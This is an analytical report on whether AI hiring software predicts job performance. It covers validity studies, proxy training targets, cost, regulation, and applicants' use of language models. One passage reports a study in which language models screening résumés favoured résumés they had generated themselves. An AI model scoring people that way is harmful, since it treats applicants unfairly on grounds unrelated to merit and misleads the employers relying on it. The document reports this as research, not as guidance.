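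Four of the studies described earlier tested a learned predictor and a conventional one on the same people and the same outcome. The learned predictor did better at the Chinese warehouses, where it was compared with a scoring rule that experts wrote by hand, and in Avery and colleagues' experiment, where the outcome was finding a new job. Only the managers and the graduates in Koenig and colleagues' article had scores from both a model and human raters as well as a supervisor's rating of their performance. Weighted by the number of people, the average correlation with the supervisor's rating is .17 for the model and .15 for the human raters. With 446 people, that difference has a margin of error of about .07 if the two kinds of score correlate .70, as they did for the graduates, so either method could be modestly better.

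In both studies, the model was trained to reproduce human scores, and people and software scored the same material. The studies therefore test whether software can replace the human scorer. They don't test whether a recorded interview predicts job performance as well as a conversation with a trained interviewer who asks follow-up questions, or whether either predicts it better than an ability test.

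The study at the technology company comes closest to comparing a learned model with ordinary tests. Adding the model to the company's existing tests raised the explained variance from 2.4% to 5.2%, equivalent to raising the correlation from about .15 to .23. With only 135 people, adding a column of random numbers would have raised the explained variance by about 0.7 percentage points on average, so chance may account for part of the gain. The result still suggests that the model added something the tests had missed.

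### Equal validity is not equal cost

A method with lower validity can still be the better choice if the employer can use it on every applicant. Liff and colleagues assume that a person needs 30 minutes to rate a recorded interview, so rating 25,000 a year would take 12,500 hours.

Suppose a firm has 1,000 applicants for 100 jobs and 100 hours for rating, enough for people to rate 200 interviews. If it picks those 200 at random and hires the higher-rated half, and the ratings have a validity of .42, the people hired will perform on average 0.34 standard deviations better than a random draw. Software with a validity of .31 that scores all 1,000 gives a gain of 0.54 standard deviations, because the firm hires the top tenth instead of the top half. People would have to rate about 400 interviews to match that, and rating all 1,000 would give a gain of 0.74.

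A sensible résumé screen would narrow the gap by improving the group that people interview. The calculation also treats the .31 as known, but it is uncertain. For jobs with few applicants, the advantage of scale disappears and the higher validity of structured interviews matters more.

### What a decisive study would look like

The study would start with applicants, before anyone is hired. Each would take a short ability test and answer structured questions. Software and trained people would score the answers separately. The firm would hire by its usual method without seeing the new scores, as employers did in the US Employment Service's programme.

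Some months later, two supervisors would rate each new employee for research only, and the firm would add a record of output or errors. Having two raters per person lets the researchers estimate interrater reliability from their own data instead of using .60 from other studies. Because every applicant has every score, the researchers can also calculate the U ratio for each method directly. A firm that tests only its current employees can use the cheaper method that Sackett and colleagues suggest, which is to test some new applicants as well.

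As an extra step, Liff and colleagues propose randomly assigning applicants to live or recorded interviews and having both people and software score each interview. This would separate the effects of format and scoring. Follow-up questions in a live interview might draw out more evidence about the applicant, or might only make interviews less consistent.

Sample size decides whether such a study could settle anything. These are the numbers of employees with performance data needed for an 80% chance of detecting a gap in observed validity of .08, tested at the usual 5% level:

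| Comparison | Assumed validities | Correlation between the scores | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and people scoring the same answers | .24 and .32 | .66 | About 750 |
| The same, with weaker agreement | .24 and .32 | .43 | About 1,250 |
| Software and an ability test | .24 and .16 | .30 | About 1,600 |
| Software and people scoring different applicants | .24 and .32 | None | About 4,150 in total |

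The agreement figures come from HireVue's own raters and from the recruiters in Avery and colleagues' experiment. Comparing only people scored both ways cuts the sample by more than two-thirds, to 750, which is still more than ten times the size of a typical validity study.

Large recruiters could run such a study. In about four months, the firm in Jabarian and Henkel's experiment made more than 5,000 job offers to applicants assigned to an AI or a human interviewer. One employer's results would show only how the methods compare in its own jobs, so the study would need repeating in work that depends less on talking than call-centre work does. Independent researchers should register the analysis beforehand and publish the results whichever method predicts performance best.

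### What the law asks employers to show

American federal law requires employers to produce evidence of validity only when a hiring method passes one racial or gender group at a substantially lower rate than another. The employer must then show that the method is related to the job. The government's 1978 *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* set out how, and Campion notes that they apply to machine learning as they do to any other method.

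An employer can meet that duty without a validity coefficient by showing content validity, meaning that the method tests what the job requires. A customer-service simulation could qualify without anyone checking whether high scorers become better employees. If a score produces equal pass rates across groups, the employer may never have to show validity, even if the score predicts nothing.

Enforcement has also weakened since April 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal pass rates. Applicants can still bring such cases themselves under the Civil Rights Act, which the order did not change.

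Newer laws aimed at hiring software mostly require something other than evidence that it predicts job performance. New York City's law requires tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement to have an independent bias audit every year, with the results published. The audit compares how demographic groups fare, so software that scored applicants at random would do very well, while an ability test that predicts performance could do badly.

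Illinois requires employers that use AI to analyse video interviews to tell applicants, explain what the software measures and get their consent. Employers that rely only on the software to choose whom to interview in person must also report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state. These requirements don't cover job performance. Colorado passed a broader law on automated decisions in 2024 but postponed it before it took effect.

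The European Union's AI Act, also from 2024, classifies hiring software as high-risk. It requires developers to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and declare how they measured it, though the European Commission proposed in 2025 to delay these requirements. The Act does not require developers to measure accuracy against job performance, so a developer could report how closely its software matches recruiters' decisions.

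## What happens when a model is trained on a stand-in for performance?

A developer that reports how closely its software matches recruiters' decisions is judging it on a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in that a model learns to predict in place of the outcome the employer wants. Developers use stand-ins because performance data are scarce. In a later version of *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) had training data on nearly 49,000 applicants to a Fortune 500 firm. The firm's recruiters had decided whether to interview each applicant, but only 296 applicants had a job performance rating.

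### The targets in use

Each common target misses part of what an employer means by good work and rewards something else.

| Target the model learns to predict | What it leaves out | What it lets in |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewers' ratings | Effort, and skills that don't show in conversation | Polish and the interviewer's tastes |
| Past hiring decisions | How well anyone worked | Recruiters' habits and the number of vacancies that year |
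| Retention | The quality of the work | A lack of better offers elsewhere |
| Supervisors' ratings | Work the supervisor doesn't see | Liking and leniency |
| Resemblance to top staff | Whether weaker staff have the same traits | Whatever got people hired in the first place |

*Ground(less) Truth* (2023), a paper on proxies in decision software, uses the term "omitted payoffs bias" for cases where people care about things that the training target doesn't record.

 

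*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) argues that perhaps the most important way bias gets into a model is through training it to predict a human judgement rather than an outside measure of the work. Its main example is past hiring decisions, but managers' assessments and customers' ratings are human judgements too. Li and colleagues cite an ethnographer who heard a recruiter at an elite firm say, "Anyone who plays squash I love." A model trained on that recruiter's choices would score squash players higher.

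Scoring applicants by their resemblance to top staff has a different weakness, which is that it can reward traits that are just as common among the worst staff. Suppose 70% of a firm's best salespeople played team sports, and so did 70% of its worst. Playing team sports then doesn't predict sales performance, but a model that looks only at the best salespeople will reward it if, say, 40% of applicants played. One audit of a résumé model, also cited by Li and colleagues, found that the model most favoured the name Jared and having played lacrosse at school.

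Even when output is easy to count, employers have to choose how to measure it. At a data-entry firm, measuring total output rather than output per hour favours people who work long hours, and home life affects how many hours people can work.

An employer that uses a general-purpose language model without training it still relies on a stand-in for performance, the scoring guide. In *Towards Smarter Hiring*, Maity, Deroy and Sarkar (2025) had nine older models score 3,890 mock interview answers on fluency, coherence, politeness, relevance, conciseness and grammar. The scores from GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo were close to those of three human resources managers. The answers came from students who spoke English as a second language, and nobody measured how they later performed in a job. All six qualities describe how well a person communicates, so even perfect agreement with the managers would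 leave most of job performance unmeasured.

### How little agreement guarantees

HireVue's scores correlate .66 with trained raters' scores, and structured interviews have an average validity of .42. If the model's scores carry no information about performance beyond what the ratings contain, its validity is the product of the two:

.66 × .42 = .28

That is two-thirds of the interview's own validity. But the assumption does a lot of work. The two correlations alone allow any validity in this range:

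.66 × .42 ± √((1 − .66²) × (1 − .42²)) = .28 ± .68

The correlation between the model's scores and job performance could be anywhere from −.40 to .96. We can treat each correlation as the cosine of the angle between two arrows. The model's arrow is 49 degrees from the ratings arrow, which is 65 degrees from the performance arrow. The angle between the model and performance arrows can therefore range from 16 degrees, if they lie on the same side of the ratings arrow, to 114 degrees, if they lie on opposite sides. These angles correspond to correlations of .96 and −.40.

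The model's validity is at the top of the range if it departs from the raters almost only where they are wrong, and at the bottom if it has picked up their mistakes and missed what they got right. Neither extreme is likely, but these two figures rule out a validity of zero only if the model's agreement with the raters is above .91. HireVue's ratings have a reliability of .66, which caps any model's correlation with them at about .81.

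A model can match its raters closely and still hardly predict later performance, as happened with the one that scored managers' written answers in Koenig and colleagues' article.

### How a model can beat its raters, or copy their mistakes

A rating has a consistent part, which other raters would share, and a random part that depends on the rater's mood or attention. A model can't predict the random part from a new applicant's answer, so it learns only the consistent part. Random noise also lowers two of the correlations used above, the model's agreement with the ratings and the ratings' validity. Removing it from both means dividing the product by the reliability of the ratings:

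model's validity = agreement × raters' validity / reliability of the ratings

With an agreement of .66 and a raters' validity of .42, the results are:

| Reliability of the ratings | Model's validity |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | .28 |
| .80 | .35 |
| .66 | .42 |
| .55 | .50 |

A model predicts performance better than its raters whenever its agreement with them is higher than their reliability. This probably helps explain why the model in Koenig and colleagues' email exercise predicted supervisors' ratings better than the assessors whose scores it was trained on. For HireVue, agreement and reliability are both .66, so the formula gives the model the same validity as the raters. The estimate from its five employers, .31 after correcting for noisy performance measures, is closer to the simple product of .28. Perhaps the model failed to capture some of the most useful things the raters noticed, or perhaps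 human ratings would also have predicted less well than usual at those employers.

The formula assumes that raters' errors are random. If most raters favour the same irrelevant quality, the model will learn it as readily as a relevant one. Liff and colleagues acknowledge that a model will reflect any errors in its target. As one precaution, they drew the answers for each competency from a separate set of interviews, so that a rater's impression of one answer could not carry over to another from the same applicant.

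Inconsistent decisions can even help a model trained on a firm's hiring records. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) models a recruiter who prefers the weaker of two types of candidate but sometimes picks the stronger type because of mood or other accidents. The records show only who got an offer, so a candidate who failed the interview looks the same as one who was never interviewed.

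Suppose the stronger type passes 30% of interviews and the weaker type 20%. If the recruiter picks the stronger type for interview 10% of the time, 3% of the stronger candidates in the records have offers, against 18% of the weaker ones. A model fitted to these records will rank the weaker type higher. If the recruiter picks the stronger type 45% of the time, the figures are 13.5% and 11%, and the model will rank the stronger type higher. The ranking switches when the recruiter picks the stronger type 40% of the time. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, concludes that labels from very consistent experts may make worse training data. A firm could avoid much of this problem by also recording whom it interviewed, so that it could compare the 30% with the 20% directly.

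Cowgill tested the theory at a large company hiring software engineers. The company trained a model to predict who would pass its interviews, then let the model override its résumé screeners in randomly chosen cases. Candidates picked only by the model were 14% more likely to pass a double-blind interview and get an offer than candidates picked by both the model and the screeners. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. The gains came mostly from unusual candidates, such as those without a referral or a degree from an elite college, whom screeners had judged inconsistently. This is the best evidence that training on a stand-in can lead to hires who perform better, although it comes from one company and one kind of job.

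### Amazon's résumé model

*Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters story citing five people familiar with the project, reports that an Amazon team began building software in 2014 to score résumés and give applicants one to five stars. The team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from résumés, mostly from men, that the company had received over ten years.

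By 2015 Amazon had found that its models' scores for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". They gave little weight to common programming skills and favoured verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon removed the effect of the terms it had found, but could not rule out similar effects from others.

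Besides being biased, the models often recommended unqualified people, and their results were almost random when Amazon shut the project down. About 2,500 of the 50,000 terms would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance, whatever outcome the models were trained to predict, so a model needs a great deal of data to separate useful words from accidental matches. Poor data and overfitting may therefore explain the near-random results better than the choice of target.

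Dastin does not report which outcome the models learned to predict. They may have learned to favour people like those Amazon had hired, or simply people like its past applicants. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. The case shows how a model can learn a pattern from old applications, but the story reports no validity coefficient, so it is not evidence of how well such models usually predict performance.

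### Video scores checked against interviews

Singhania, Unnam and Aggarwal chose their training target much more carefully in *Grading video interviews with fairness considerations* (2020). They worked for Aspiring Minds, a testing company owned by SHL, and objected to models that predict who gets hired, because such models spread existing biases. They instead had at least five raters from varied ethnic backgrounds score each of 5,845 videos for positive emotion, confidence and engagement. The models used facial movements and tone of voice, and their scores correlated .65 to .68 with the raters' averages.

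To validate the scores, however, the researchers went back to hiring judgements. They used three companies in India and China that were hiring product engineers:

| Company | Applicants | Outcome | Correlation using all three scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 59 | Hired after a separate interview | .40 |
| B | 226 | Hired after a separate interview | .29 |
| C | 56 | Staff's rating of the same videos | .56 |

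The scores could not have influenced the companies' staff, who did not see them. But the researchers used the same applicants to set the weights on the three scores and to calculate the correlations, which inflates the correlations. A standard adjustment lowers them to about .34, .27 and .52. The highest is from the company whose staff judged the same videos the software scored, which suggests that some of the agreement comes from the shared material rather than from suitability for the job.

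A correlation with hiring decisions is also only indirect evidence that the scores predict job performance. If company B's interviews were as good as the average structured interview, and the scores predicted performance only through their link to hiring decisions, multiplying the .27 correlation by the interviews' .42 validity would give the scores a validity of about .11. With an average unstructured interview, it would be .05. The researchers left testing the scores against job performance for future work.

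Targets like these are easier to predict, which gives developers a reason to prefer them. Liff and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which models predicted interviewers' ratings of applicants' personality twice as accurately as they predicted applicants' descriptions of themselves. The interviewers' ratings come from the same recordings that the models analyse, so the higher accuracy does not show that those ratings are the better target.

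### When the target changes who is picked

The clearest test of label choice, or which outcome a model is trained to predict, comes from health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that American health systems use to find patients who need extra care. The software predicted each patient's medical costs as a stand-in for how much care they needed.

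The model predicted cost accurately for both Black and White patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, they had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

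The researchers then trained new models in the same way on the same patients, changing only the target. This is what happens if each of two models picks the 1.3% of patients it ranks highest:

| Target | Share of chosen patients who are Black | Share of all costs they account for | Share of all chronic illnesses they account for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 17.2% | 10.0% | 4.7% |
| Chronic illnesses | 29.2% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

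Each model predicted its own target best, but the models' predictions were highly correlated overall, and each predicted the other's target reasonably well. Even so, in a slightly larger high-risk group, the Black share was 14.1% with the cost model and 26.7% with the illness model. An employer could likewise swap one reasonable target for another, see little change in the average score, and hire quite different people from the top of the list.

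Hiring models are also sensitive to the outcome they are trained on. Li and colleagues compared résumé models trained on different outcomes at the Fortune 500 firm. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 9.4% of the people recruiters chose to interview, 4.2% of those selected by an ordinary model trained on who was hired, and under 2% of those selected by one trained on who received an offer. The two outcomes differ only in whether the applicant accepted. When the models included a bonus for uncertain predictions, the shares were 24.3% for the hiring model and about 15% for the offer model. In Minneapolis, Sajjadiani and colleagues' retention model picked teachers who stayed longer but got lower ratings.

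Li and colleagues also used the firm's data to train a model to copy recruiters. The model ranked an interviewed applicant above a rejected one 77% of the time, but among applicants who got an interview, its score had almost no relation to being hired. When this model and the one trained on hires disagreed about whom to select, 5% to 8% of the recruiter-trained model's preferred candidates were hired, compared with 17% to 20% of the other model's.

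That comparison favours the second model, which was trained to predict hiring, so job performance is a fairer test. Among the 296 people with ratings, applicants whom the recruiter-copying model preferred were, if anything, less likely to get a top rating. The model trained on hires had a positive but statistically insignificant relation with top ratings, and the one trained on offers had a significant positive relation. Both results are weak evidence, because only about 13% of workers got a top rating, which would be fewer than 40 people here. The firm also had ratings only for people its recruiters had already let through, which restricts the range of the recruiter-copying score most.

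### Goodhart's law in a fixed pool of applicants

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government uses them for control. Goodhart's law is usually shortened to say that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. This happens partly because people change their behaviour, as applicants may when they learn what software rewards, but it can also happen when nobody reacts.

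If performance rises in a straight line with the score, being more selective always raises the average performance of those hired, though by less than it raises their scores. If the line bends downward at high scores, being more selective can lower average performance. This might happen if fluent answers go with good work up to a point, beyond which extra polish mainly reflects practice at talking. The table compares two scores that both have a validity of .28. For the first, performance follows a straight line. For the second, performance peaks among people who score 1.4 standard deviations above average and then declines (forecast performance is .28z − .10(z² − 1), where z is the standardised score).

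| Share of applicants hired | Average score of those hired | Performance, straight line | Performance, bent line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 30% | 1.16 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 0.94 | −0.10 |

An employer that hires 30% or more of applicants loses little from the bend. An employer that hires the top 1% loses most of its gain, and one that hires the top 0.1% would do better choosing at random. The validity coefficient is the same for all of these employers, so it can't be used to tell them apart, but a plot of performance against scores can show the difference if the study includes enough high scorers. The firm that Li and colleagues studied rejected 95% of applicants at the résumé stage and hired about a tenth of those it interviewed, or roughly 0.5% overall. Software that screens at that rate selects from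 the range of scores where validation studies have the fewest people.

Developers also optimise for the stand-in when they build the model. As a model gets better at predicting a target such as supervisors' ratings, it reproduces any consistent pattern in them, including favouritism. The last gains in accuracy may come mostly from predicting parts of the ratings that don't reflect performance. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) derives conditions under which leaving information out of a model makes it predict the true outcome better, even though it predicts the stand-in worse. Choosing among a few hundred applicants with a fixed score optimises for the stand-in less strongly than training does, because the employer can pick only from the people who applied.

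### Isn't every criterion a proxy?

Classic methods arguably have the same problem, since nearly every figure for ability tests and interviews is also a correlation with supervisors' ratings. Part of the .42 correlation for structured interviews may reflect likeability rather than job performance.

The figures are correct, but a model trained to predict supervisors' ratings also picks up the biases that supervisors share, while an ability test's fixed answer key matches those biases only by accident. Empirically keyed biodata has the same weakness as the model. Its high average validity of .38 can't settle the matter, because most of the evidence for it also comes from ratings.

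A better test is to train a model on one imperfect measure and check its scores against another. HireVue's scores do reasonably well on this test. They were built to predict interview ratings, but they correlate .26 on average with revenue, quality scores and customer satisfaction at three employers, and .21 with supervisors' ratings at the other two. Cowgill's model, trained on interview results, also picked more productive engineers. The score for managers' written answers failed the test. The recruiter-copying model at the Fortune 500 firm appears to have failed too, though its sample was small.

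A model trained on a flawed stand-in for performance can still improve on the employer's current method, which is often a recruiter's quick reading of a résumé.

### What helps

The most direct remedy is to train on something closer to the work. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* cites studies in which training on the true outcome, where that was feasible, made predictions more accurate and reduced racial gaps. In hiring, that usually means training on records of output or errors, but these records are also flawed, and few firms have enough of them to train a model. A firm with records for only a few hundred people can instead use them to check a model trained on something else, as Cowgill did.

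Combining several targets helps if their errors differ. If supervisors' ratings and an output record each correlate .63 with true performance and their errors are unrelated, their average correlates .75 with true performance. If their errors overlap enough for the two measures to correlate .70 with each other, the average correlates only .68 with true performance. The weights also matter. The Chinese warehouse company's heavy weight on turnover roughly halved its score's correlation with productivity.

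An easier option is to leave out suspect information, as HireVue did with tone of voice and facial expression. Removing obvious terms, as Amazon did, gives weaker protection because other words can carry the same information.

Human review may correct only a small part of a model's error. Doctors could override the health-care software, and 19.2% of the patients they enrolled were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if they had enrolled patients at random within each level of the software's score, and 26.9% if they had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health within each level. Cowgill found that recruiters who were told the model's judgement deferred to it.

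Managers add more when they and the software agree less. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2025) proves this for a simplified process in which an algorithm makes a shortlist and a manager hires from it. If the accuracy of each stays the same, the quality of those hired falls as the two agree more, because the second judgment adds less information. For example, if two scores each have a validity of .30, their sum has a validity of .42 when they are unrelated, .33 when they correlate .66, and .31 when they correlate .90. In the paper's simulations, which used data from eight technology firms and nearly 800,000 applications, shortlisting equal numbers of men and women did little to raise the share of women hired when the algorithm closely matched the manager's preferences. Training a model to imitate the manager who will make the final choice is therefore a poor use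 of the model.

Re-validation can reveal a faulty training target only if it uses a different outcome. The health-care software would have passed any audit that compared its predictions with patients' costs. An employer whose model learned from interview ratings should check it against output, errors or research-only supervisor ratings, and look separately at the highest scorers. An employer needs performance data on about 200 employees for an 80% chance of detecting a validity of .20, so smaller firms would need to pool their results or ask the vendor for a pooled study.

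## Do the scores stay valid once applicants respond to them?

A validity study describes one group of applicants and the tools they had at the time. Applicants now write with language models, some withdraw when an employer asks for a recorded interview, and jobs and software keep changing after the study ends. Any of these can make a score predict performance less well than it did in the study.

### Applications written with a language model

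On Freelancer.com, employers post one-off jobs and workers bid for them with a price and a short written proposal. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, had a language model grade proposals for coding jobs from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely each one was tailored to the job. They then checked whether hired workers with higher-graded proposals were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

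| | Before ChatGPT | After late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Standard deviation of grades | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Change in the chance of a five-star job, per extra point | +1.7 percentage points | 0 |
| Price cut that helped a bid as much as one standard deviation of grade | $26 | $15 |

The correlation between the grade and five-star completion was about .11 among 8,185 workers hired in the earlier period and about zero among 1,659 hired in the later period. The drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. The .11 probably understates the original link, because employers had already used the proposals to choose whom to hire.

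Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on a proposal got higher grades, and the average proposal took only about a minute and a half. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took longer got lower grades. Workers who spent more time were still more likely to earn five stars, but their effort no longer showed in their proposals. Because this compares two periods, changes in the jobs themselves could also have contributed.

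Employers also relied less on the grade, whose weight in a statistical model of their choices fell by almost two-thirds. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.8 million bids on the same site around the launch of the AI tool in April 2023. The correlation between how well a cover letter matched the job and whether the employer contacted the worker fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, since employers could not tell which letters had used it. The correlation between workers' reputation scores and employer contact rose by 22%, which may make it harder for newcomers to get started.

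*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) uses a 2023 experiment to isolate the effect of the writing tool. In it, 343 people wrote pitches for jobs or start-up funding, in a field they knew and in one they didn't, first alone and then with ChatGPT. Experienced evaluators judged whether each writer had worked in the field. ChatGPT made the evaluators' errors 4% to 9% larger, even though they knew which pitches had used it.

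The researchers' model shows why the effect can go either way. Suppose that a pitch's quality is the sum of the writer's expertise, a boost from AI and random noise, and that quality correlates .50 with expertise when nobody has AI. If expertise has a variance of 1, the boost a variance of 0.5, and the two a covariance of c, the correlation becomes

(1 + c) / √(4.5 + 2c)

| Who gains most from AI | c | Correlation of pitch quality with expertise |
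|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | −0.3 | .35 |
| Neither group | 0 | .47 |
| Experts | +0.3 | .58 |

Over the whole sample, ChatGPT seemed to help non-experts slightly more than experts. Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, it helped experts more, and evaluators' accuracy improved. The loss in this experiment is much milder than the collapse on Freelancer.com, possibly because the grade there mostly reflected effort, which a writing tool replaces completely, while a pitch can still show what its writer knows.

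In *Labor Market Signals* (Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, 2025), 137 Dutch university students wrote cover letters to four large companies, some with randomly assigned access to ChatGPT. Recruiters rated the assisted letters 0.22 standard deviations higher, with the largest gains among weaker applicants, but were no more likely to want to interview the applicants. The gains came in the introductions and closings, while recruiters cared most about motivation. In a second experiment, recruiters were no better than chance at spotting AI-assisted letters, according to a university newsletter's summary, SUFE's *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market* (2026).

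Software may score AI-assisted applications differently from recruiters. When the researchers had ChatGPT grade the letters without telling it which ones it had helped write, it consistently gave those letters higher marks. The higher marks may have been partly deserved, since recruiters also preferred those letters. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) tested for this bias with 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common. Models used as screeners favoured résumés they had generated over equivalent ones written by people or by other models. An applicant's score can therefore depend partly on whether they used the same model as the employer.

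### Recorded interviews and unsupervised tests

Even before ChatGPT, people scored higher on ability tests when they were unsupervised. *Influence of Proctored Remote Versus Onsite Assessment on Candidate Scores* (Campion, Campion and Strah, 2025) cites a 2020 meta-analysis of more than 100,000 people in which unsupervised scores were 0.20 standard deviations higher than supervised ones, and 0.27 higher when the stakes were high. It also summarises laboratory studies in which ChatGPT raised scores considerably on recorded interviews and slightly on situational judgement tests, and itself did very well on personality questionnaires.

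Hickman, Dunlop and Wolf found in *The performance of large language models on quantitative and verbal ability tests* (2024) that ChatGPT did well on verbal questions but not always on quantitative ones. Current models are much better at mathematics. Hickman says in Virginia Tech's *The days of unproctored testing may be over* (2025) that few if any unsupervised tests will remain safe. The article cites an industry survey in which nearly a third of applicants used language models on such tests.

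Evidence from real hiring is less alarming so far. In *Testing After ChatGPT*, Dabdoub and Pool found almost no change in large archives of applicants' scores on two cognitive tests and a personality test after ChatGPT's release. In *Candidate generative AI use in pre-hire employment assessments*, Robie, Wingate and colleagues (2026) asked 5,675 applicants in 2024 whether they had used generative AI on a real pre-hire test. Fewer than 3% said they had used it on its own, and up to 19% said they had combined it with resources such as search engines. Reported use had risen by 2025. It was not systematically related to applicants' job-fit scores, though people may not admit to cheating.

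How well the scores predict performance depends heavily on how many applicants use AI. Suppose an unsupervised test has a validity of .31, AI users all score 1.5 standard deviations above the other applicants' average, and AI use is unrelated to ability or performance.

| Share of applicants using AI | Rise in average score | Validity | Performance gain from hiring the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
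| 0% | 0 | .31 | 0.54 |
| 10% | 0.15 | .27 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.45 | .20 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0.75 | .15 | 0.20 |

The gain, in standard deviations, falls faster than the validity because AI users are concentrated at the top of the list, where the employer hires. Dabdoub and Pool's flat averages suggest that few applicants got this much help on those tests, but a weaker applicant pool could have offset the effect of some cheating.

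Applicants' use of AI doesn't always damage validity. Lievens and Dunlop (2025), in *Effects of applicants' use of Generative AI in personnel selection*, compare AI to a test coach and set out three scenarios, some of them good for employers. If AI raised every applicant's score by the same amount, for example, the average would rise but the ranking would not change. Mirowska, in *A Consideration of Immediate and Long‐Term Consequences of Generative AI Usage*, replies that employers first have to decide what they want to measure, or AI use could undermine the prediction of performance.

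Applicants also behave differently when they believe software is judging them, even when they don't use AI to help them. *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior* (Goergen, De Bellis and Klesse, 2026), which covers more than 13,000 participants, found that they emphasise analytical strengths and play down empathy and creativity. Another study, described in the University of Georgia's *Interviewing with AI?*, found that people exaggerated in interviews for an AI evaluator. The AI scored them as highly as people who described the same qualifications honestly, while human raters generally marked them down. A model trained on answers given to human interviewers may therefore have to score rather different answers once it is in use.

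### Who drops out of recorded interviews

Avery and colleagues, whose AI scores predicted later employment, also measured how many applicants each interview format caused to drop out. After the first screening stage, they randomly assigned applicants to a recorded interview, a live online interview, or no interview. The no-interview group only had to click a link to confirm they were still interested.

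| Applicants who continued | No interview | Live online interview | Recorded interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 85% | 68% | 40% |
| College degree or higher | 87% | 67% | 41% |
| Top quarter by résumé score | 89% | 70% | 40% |
| Top tenth by experience | 89% | 78% | 36% |

The recorded interview cut the share of applicants who continued by 45 percentage points, compared with 17 for the live one. The live group had only 94 people, so its figure could be off by about nine points either way, and the figures for its subgroups are even less precise.

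Strong applicants dropped out at about the same rate as everyone else, or slightly faster, so the recorded interview didn't filter out weak applicants or badly lower the average quality of those who stayed. The main problem is that the firm has fewer people to choose from. In the earlier example of a firm with 1,000 applicants for 100 jobs, software with a validity of .31 produced a gain of 0.54 standard deviations by scoring everyone. If only 400 complete the interview, the firm must hire a quarter of them instead of a tenth, and the gain falls to 0.39. Having people rate 200 randomly chosen interviews gave a gain of 0.34, which drop-out need not reduce because the firm can invite more applicants to reach 200. Drop-out therefore cuts the software's advantage over human raters from 0.20 to 0.05.

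Women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to finish a recorded interview, but just as likely to continue when the hiring process didn't include one. To find out why people leave, the researchers showed 606 people with suitable skills an invitation to either a recorded or a live interview. Those invited to a recorded interview thought the employer had invited 35% of applicants, compared with 21% for a live one, and rated the process as less fair (6.6 out of 10, compared with 7.8). People who thought the employer had invited more applicants, or that the process was less fair, said they were less likely to complete the interview. The expected time and effort did not differ significantly between the formats.

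### Scores that go out of date

A model trained on old applications can become less valid even if the model itself doesn't change. Galdin and Silbert chose not to grade proposals with a model trained on which ones had succeeded before ChatGPT, because the features that predicted success then depended on how workers wrote at the time. An employer that trained a model on its 2021 applications may be rewarding well-tailored writing that applicants can now produce with one click.

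Jobs also change, which may be why even ability tests, with their fixed answer keys, predict performance less well in this century's studies than in older ones. A model trained to predict performance is vulnerable to changes in the work and in applicants' answers, and to updates to the underlying language model, which can shift scores overnight. Campion lists changing data as a technical challenge that may reduce validity over time.

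Few employers could detect the loss from their own performance data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in validity from .24 to .12, a firm would need about 1,000 employees with performance ratings from before the change and another 1,000 from after it. It would also have to wait months for the later ratings, and by then applicants might have newer tools.

Applicants' scores give a faster warning. About 1,600 applicants in each period are enough to detect a shift of 0.10 standard deviations in the average score, and the average grade on Freelancer.com rose by 0.8. A shift shows that the applicants no longer resemble those in the original study, but not that validity has fallen. Checking the model against recruiters' ratings is a weaker safeguard, because recruiters can't reliably recognise AI-assisted writing either.

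### Older methods face some of the same threats

Applicants could choose flattering answers on personality and integrity questionnaires long before language models existed, and supervision doesn't stop them. They have also long been coached for interviews and shared test questions. Validity estimates from real applicants already include the effects of faking and coaching at the time, but estimates from current employees, who have less reason to fake, may not. Older estimates for any method that applicants complete alone also predate tools that can produce a good answer in seconds.

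Some developers hope to avoid faked questionnaires by having a model infer personality from what applicants write or say. Campion reports that these scores correlate with ordinary personality tests, but that nobody has yet shown they predict job performance.

A supervised work sample is harder to game. A mechanic who has to repair a motor in front of an assessor can practise beforehand but can't have the repair done for them. Supervised ability tests and job knowledge tests are similarly protected as long as the questions stay secret, and a live structured interview leaves less room for hidden help than a recorded one. Cost is a disadvantage of these methods, and work samples suit only people who already know the trade.

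### Remedies and what they cost

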